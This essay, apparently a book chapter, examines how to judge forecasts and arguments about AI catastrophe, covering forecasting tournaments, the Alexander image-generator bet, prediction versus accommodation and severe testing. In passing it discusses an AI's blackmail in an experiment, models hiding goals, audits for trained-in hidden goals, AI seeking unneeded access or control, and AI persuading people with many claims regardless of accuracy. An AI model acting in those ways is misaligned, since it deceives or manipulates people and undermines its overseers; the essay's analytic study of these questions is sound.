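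Forecasters in the Covid experiment also predicted the total number of deaths, which could be checked. Their median forecast for the United States was about 280,000 in 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The forecasters badly underestimated the epidemic even though they had strong records and a reward for careful work, and even though their two teams largely agreed about which policies would help.

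Agreement between separate teams is weak evidence against a shared error. Suppose everyone's forecast is 100,000 deaths too low because of an assumption they all make, and individual mistakes add a standard deviation of 40,000. Averaging twelve people's forecasts reduces that standard deviation to about 12,000, so two such teams would usually end up less than 20,000 deaths apart. Both would still be about 100,000 too low. Adding more forecasters would bring the teams' averages closer together but would not reduce the shared error.

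Scoring forecasts by agreement can give the better forecaster a worse score. In the olympiad forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2022, superforecasters gave an AI gold medal a 2.3% chance and experts gave it 8.6%. Suppose another forecaster had said 50%. The table scores her and someone who said 2.3%, first against the experts' 8.6% and then against what happened. Lower is better in both columns.

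| Forecast | Squared distance from the experts | Brier score after the gold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.171 | 0.25 |

The person who said 50% would have lost the bonus, and we know she had the better forecast only because the question was settled. A question about 2100 will not be settled in time to correct such a scoring error.

The choice of panel matters just as much when the panels disagree. Suppose organisers score sceptics about AI against other sceptics, and concerned researchers against other concerned researchers. A sceptic who says 0.1% and a concerned researcher who says 20% could both earn almost perfect scores and pass every consistency check. A government would then have some reason to think that neither person was bluffing, careless or confused, but their estimates would still differ by a factor of 200.

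## Judging the reasoning itself

A government can still examine the arguments behind estimates of 0.1% and 20% if no score can show which is closer to the truth. It then has to judge each argument separately from its result, because a forecast's accuracy doesn't always reflect the quality of the reasoning behind it.

Suppose a town wants to know whether its river will flood this spring. Ana measures the snow in the mountains, finds that the river flooded in eight of the ten past years with that much snow, and forecasts a flood. Ben also forecasts a flood, because he dreamt about one.

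| | The river floods | The river does not flood |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sound and right | Sound and wrong |
| Ben | Unsound and right | Unsound and wrong |

Ana and Ben made the same prediction, so this spring's result cannot show which of them reasoned well. A long record could show it. If Ana is right 80% of the time and Ben's dreams do no better than a coin flip, she should be right about 16 times in twenty years and he about ten. But anyone who has seen the snow measurements and heard about the dream can already tell who reasoned better.

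A single result is only weak evidence of how a forecaster reasons, even when nobody can see her reasoning. Suppose she is equally likely to reason like Ana or like Ben. A correct forecast raises the chance that she reasons like Ana from 50% to 62%, and an incorrect one lowers it to 29%.

### A bet on pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried out DALL-E 2, a new image generator. When he asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the shapes and colours but mixed up which belonged where. Researchers call the ability it lacked compositionality, which means combining parts as a description specifies. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most of these problems. A reader called Vitor thought the failures showed that such systems had no internal model of the world, and that a true solution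 would be about as hard as building human-level AI.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander bet his opponent $100 that the best image generator on June 1, 2025 could draw at least three of five scenes. One was a woman in a library with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder, drawn in the style of stained glass. The generator had to get every detail of a scene right in at least one of ten attempts. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Some generators refused to draw people, so the two men allowed robots instead.

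Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had drawn three of the scenes, though he did not claim that it had fully mastered compositionality. His readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that grades AI output, asked ten of its raters to check. Nine accepted the best picture of a cat in a top hat. The ten split evenly on whether a llama had a bell on its tail, and none saw a farmer in the picture that was supposed to show one in a cathedral. Alexander then withdrew his claim and waited.

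| Date | Generator | Grader | Scenes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

Alexander had a stake in the result and knew what each picture was meant to contain. Surge AI also showed the pictures to people who had not seen the descriptions and asked them to guess the descriptions. None of the guesses it published mentioned a cathedral or a bell on a tail. Graders could disagree even without money at stake. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* credited Imagen 3 with four of the five scenes, one more than Alexander did.

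### What the bet left open

Vitor's forecast rested on two premises: that drawing these scenes requires real understanding, and that image generators would still lack it in 2025. Since the forecast failed, at least one premise was false, but the pictures do not show which. Someone could conclude either that GPT-4o understands what it draws or that drawing a fox wearing lipstick doesn't require understanding. In 2024, before the bet ended, Surge AI's founder, Chen, still expected Alexander to win, but he raised this problem in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, asking how well the bet measured understanding.

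The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, agreed that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so companies might have trained their systems on them. Five scenes are also a small sample, and very different mechanisms could produce the same pictures. Marcus reports in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that he found new failures within minutes. GPT-4o failed in four attempts to draw a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear.

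In the post that announced his win, Alexander had written that he saw no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. In his view, systems match deeper and deeper patterns, and we call it understanding when the patterns are as deep as those people can match. He also published an example of his own in which GPT-4o failed to correctly draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once, but admitted he could not prove the comparison was right.

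An Astral Codex Ten reader changed the colours and shapes in an example Marcus had used in 2022, and ChatGPT drew the new version correctly. This was a better test than repeating the old descriptions, because a system that had only memorised them would probably have failed on the altered ones. ChatGPT also drew a horse riding a cowboy, but it made many mistakes with a woman writing with her left hand and a watch showing 3:20.

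The failures Marcus cites are also weaker evidence than they look. His scene has about ten details. A system that gets each detail right 90% of the time would draw the whole scene correctly in only 35% of attempts, and would fail four times in a row about 18% of the time. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Even if he is right, people could still disagree about whether the failures come from a lack of understanding or from a limit on how many details a system can handle at once.

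### Predicting a fact or explaining it afterwards

Alexander committed himself before the better generators existed. Many arguments about AI instead explain results that researchers already have, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this makes the arguments weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought a theory that predicted a surprising fact must be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only the ignorant. In 1921 Keynes argued that data support a theory equally well whether it was proposed before or after they were seen. He thought predictions seem so impressive because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it.

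The philosopher Patrick Maher gave an example in favour of prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 prove correct. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss.

Bayes' rule shows why. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even someone who had given the second person only a one-in-a-trillion chance of having a reliable method should now be practically certain that they have one. The first person has given no evidence of having any method, so the chance of heads is still 50%. Predicting the tosses in advance counts for more because success is evidence of a reliable method. A reader who already knew how each person had produced the list would learn nothing more from knowing whether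 it came before or after the tosses.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, calls this the moderate view, on which a successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue in a theory. He counts Maher, Roger White, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober among its defenders. Hitchcock and Sober identify the virtue as a lower risk of overfitting, which happens when a theory follows the accidents in the data as well as the pattern.

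Suppose an engineer hangs weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilograms from a spring, and it stretches by 1.2, 1.8, 3.3, 3.9 and 5.1 centimetres. The best straight line misses every measurement slightly, by up to 0.27 centimetres. A curve with enough bends passes through all five. For a weight of 6 kilograms, the line predicts a stretch of 6.0 centimetres and the curve predicts 11.7. The curve fits the old data perfectly because it fits the small measuring errors as well as the spring's behaviour.

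The engineer fitted the line to the data too, so fitting a theory to known facts is not a mistake in itself. Colin Howson, another philosopher, gave the example of an urn that holds an unknown mixture of black and white tickets. Someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 600 are black. The draws strongly support her claim that about 60% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though she chose that figure to fit them.

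Explaining known data can have an advantage over predicting new data. Dellsén points out that scientists who already have a theory have a motive to fake data that support it, which they lack if they collect the data before working out the theory. A similar worry applies to honest experiments. If researchers who expect AI to deceive people design a test and find deception, readers have more reason to check the design than if the researchers had expected nothing.

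The most useful lesson for arguments about distant events is to count a theory's adjustable parts. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute an AI's blackmail to alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues attribute it to human-like ones, and both explanations came after the result. If one side would have explained a refusal to blackmail just as easily, by saying that the AI was only pretending to be good, its theory is like a curve with enough bends to fit any data. Each side could commit to its explanation now and use it to predict the results of the next experiments.

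### Tests that a false claim would fail

Karl Popper thought evidence should count in favour of a theory only if it came from testing a risky prediction, one that could easily have turned out wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed this idea into a standard she calls severe testing. A claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. Her standard does not require an estimate of how plausible the claim was beforehand, which helps when people's initial estimates differ as much as they do about AI.

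By this standard, the original five scenes were a weak test of whether GPT-4o has a general ability to combine parts, because a system that had trained on those scenes would probably have passed without that ability. The altered scenes were a more severe test. Neither the size of the bet nor the three-year wait affected how severe the tests were.

Common arguments on both sides of the AI dispute are hard to test. A year without a catastrophe hardly tests the claim that people will stay in control of AI, and it cannot test the claim that they will eventually lose control.

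Some premises of these arguments, such as the claim that a model has no hidden goal, can face a harder test. Suppose a laboratory trains a hidden goal into 50 models, leaves another 50 alone, and asks auditors who don't know which are which to find the hidden goals. The auditors flag 45 of the models with hidden goals and three of the others. A model without a hidden goal would then pass the audit 94% of the time, and a model with one would pass 10% of the time. If a new model passes, that gives about 3.2 bits of evidence that it has no hidden goal, compared with only 0.14 bits from friendly behaviour in ordinary use in the earlier example. Some doubt would remain, because a goal that a model acquired by accident might be harder to find than one the laboratory put there.

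### Do good explanations go with good forecasts?

Researchers can test some signs of good reasoning by comparing forecasters' written explanations with their results. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used computer programs to score nearly 100,000 explanations from two sets of tournaments, the Good Judgment Project and a 2019 contest among workers recruited online.

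One program looked for comparison classes (also called reference classes) in forecasters' explanations. When asked whether North Korea would soon launch a medium-range missile, one forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which gives a starting point for estimating the probability. A second program distinguished two kinds of complexity: dialectical, which means weighing conflicting views, often with "however", and elaborative, which means adding reasons on the same side, often with "moreover".

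The table gives correlations with accuracy in the 2019 contest.

| Feature of the explanation | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 |
| Comparison classes | 0.18 |
| Tentative words | 0.17 |
| Length | 0.12 |
| Elaborative complexity | 0.11 |
| Focus on the future | −0.09 |

In the Good Judgment Project, the correlations rose to 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity, but tentative words no longer predicted accuracy. Even a correlation of 0.32 is modest, since someone who uses comparison classes more often than 84% of other forecasters should expect to be more accurate than only about 63% of them. A model using these features was also only somewhat better than guessing at telling superforecasters' explanations from those of other trained teams, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

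Rewarding people for these features may not make them much more accurate. In one experiment, the organisers told some forecasters that their explanations would be graded on how well they followed a set of guidelines, which began with comparison classes. Karvetski and colleagues found that this added about 21 words to an explanation, when untrained people working alone wrote 32. It improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for teamwork.

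Such a program would also be unfair to arguments about AI catastrophe. It would mark them down for discussing the future and for lacking past cases, even though any argument about an unprecedented event has to discuss the future and may have no past cases to cite. A modern language model could look for subtler qualities, but someone would still have to check its grades against outcomes, and those outcomes would come from short-term questions.

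Tournaments also leave little time for careful arguments. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that organisers need 30 or more questions to identify the best forecasters. Spending ten hours on each question would take a forecaster at least 300 hours, so most people spend far less. Some forecasters who gave talks about their work spent longer preparing the talk than they had on a typical tournament question.

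### Paying for explanations that help

In their 2022 proposal for forecasting existential risks, Karger and colleagues suggested grading an explanation by what it does for its readers. Two teams would exchange explanations and then revise their forecasts. An explanation's score is the average, over everyone who read it, of

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

Here p is a reader's forecast before reading the explanation, Δ is how far the explanation moved it, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is therefore the improvement in the reader's Brier score. If an explanation moves a reader from 30% to 50% and the event happens, it scores 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. If the event does not happen, it scores 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16. An argument that persuades people of something false loses points, and it loses more the further it moves their forecasts.

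A good explanation can still lose points on a single outcome. If the true chance in the example was 50%, the explanation was exactly right, but it would lose points half the time. Its average gain would be 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its writer would need about 68 such explanations, on separate questions, for a 95% chance of a positive total. Having more people read the same explanation would not help, because the outcome would be the same for all of them.

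Nobody yet knows the outcome of a question about 2100. Karger and colleagues propose that teams judge one another's explanations. They say the highest compliment to an explanation is that it persuaded the other team to change a forecast on which that team's reputation depended. This measures persuasion, so it is useful only if accurate arguments persuade careful readers more than inaccurate ones do.

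### Persuasion without accuracy

Recent evidence suggests that ordinary readers are poor judges of accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and could win £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

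AI seems to have won by making more claims. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of conversations. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was false.

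Adding more claims seems to persuade people, but in Karvetski and colleagues' results, adding reasons on one side was only weakly related to accuracy, and weighing conflicting views was more strongly related. A reader who finds a long list of reasons convincing should therefore check a few of them before giving weight to the rest.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not study forecasters, however. Their participants were not rewarded for being right, and many policy proposals have no right answer. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People who know their forecasts will get a Brier score may be harder to mislead. Karger and colleagues' tournament would test that on questions that settle, but people might not take the same care on questions that never do.

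### Checking an argument that no outcome will test

A reader can start by splitting an argument into separate claims and asking each side how likely each claim is if the earlier ones are true. Suppose the people who estimated 20% and 0.1% answer as follows.

| Claim, if those above it are true | Worried person | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that outdoes people at most work | 90% | 90% | 1 |
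| Its goals differ from those its developers intended | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| It tries to take control | 50% | 15% | 3.3 |
| People fail to stop it, and a catastrophe follows | 75% | 5% | 15 |
| All four | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |

Evidence for the premises matters most where the two people differ. More than half of their disagreement, measured in bits, is about the last claim, whether people can stop an AI that tries to take control.

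The steps need checking too, because premises that are each likely may not support the conclusion. These four claims leave out a catastrophe that people cause by using an obedient AI as a weapon, so multiplying their probabilities understates the total risk. An argument can also depend on a weak premise that gets little attention, as Jevons's did when he dismissed the possibility of replacing coal. Applying the same argument to an older case whose outcome is known can reveal such gaps.

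Some premises persuade only people who already accept the conclusion. If the worried person says that today's friendly chatbots are hiding their real goals, she is using her second claim to interpret their friendliness, so she can't also use their friendliness as evidence for that claim. If the sceptic says that people have always controlled their machines, he assumes that advanced AI will be like earlier machines, which the worried person denies. Several premises may also depend on the same piece of evidence. A reader can check this by setting aside one experiment, estimating every claim again without it, and seeing how many estimates change.

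Finally, a reader can look for parts of the argument that can be settled now. Researchers could agree on how often models must return to a forbidden behaviour, after training to remove it, to support the second claim. They could test the third by giving models access to accounts and computers that their tasks do not require. Each side should say beforehand which results would change its figures. But if the results persuaded the sceptic to double her figure for the second claim to 30%, her estimate of catastrophe would rise only to 0.2%. Most of the remaining gap would come from the fourth claim, about which experiments on systems that people can easily switch off provide the least evidence.
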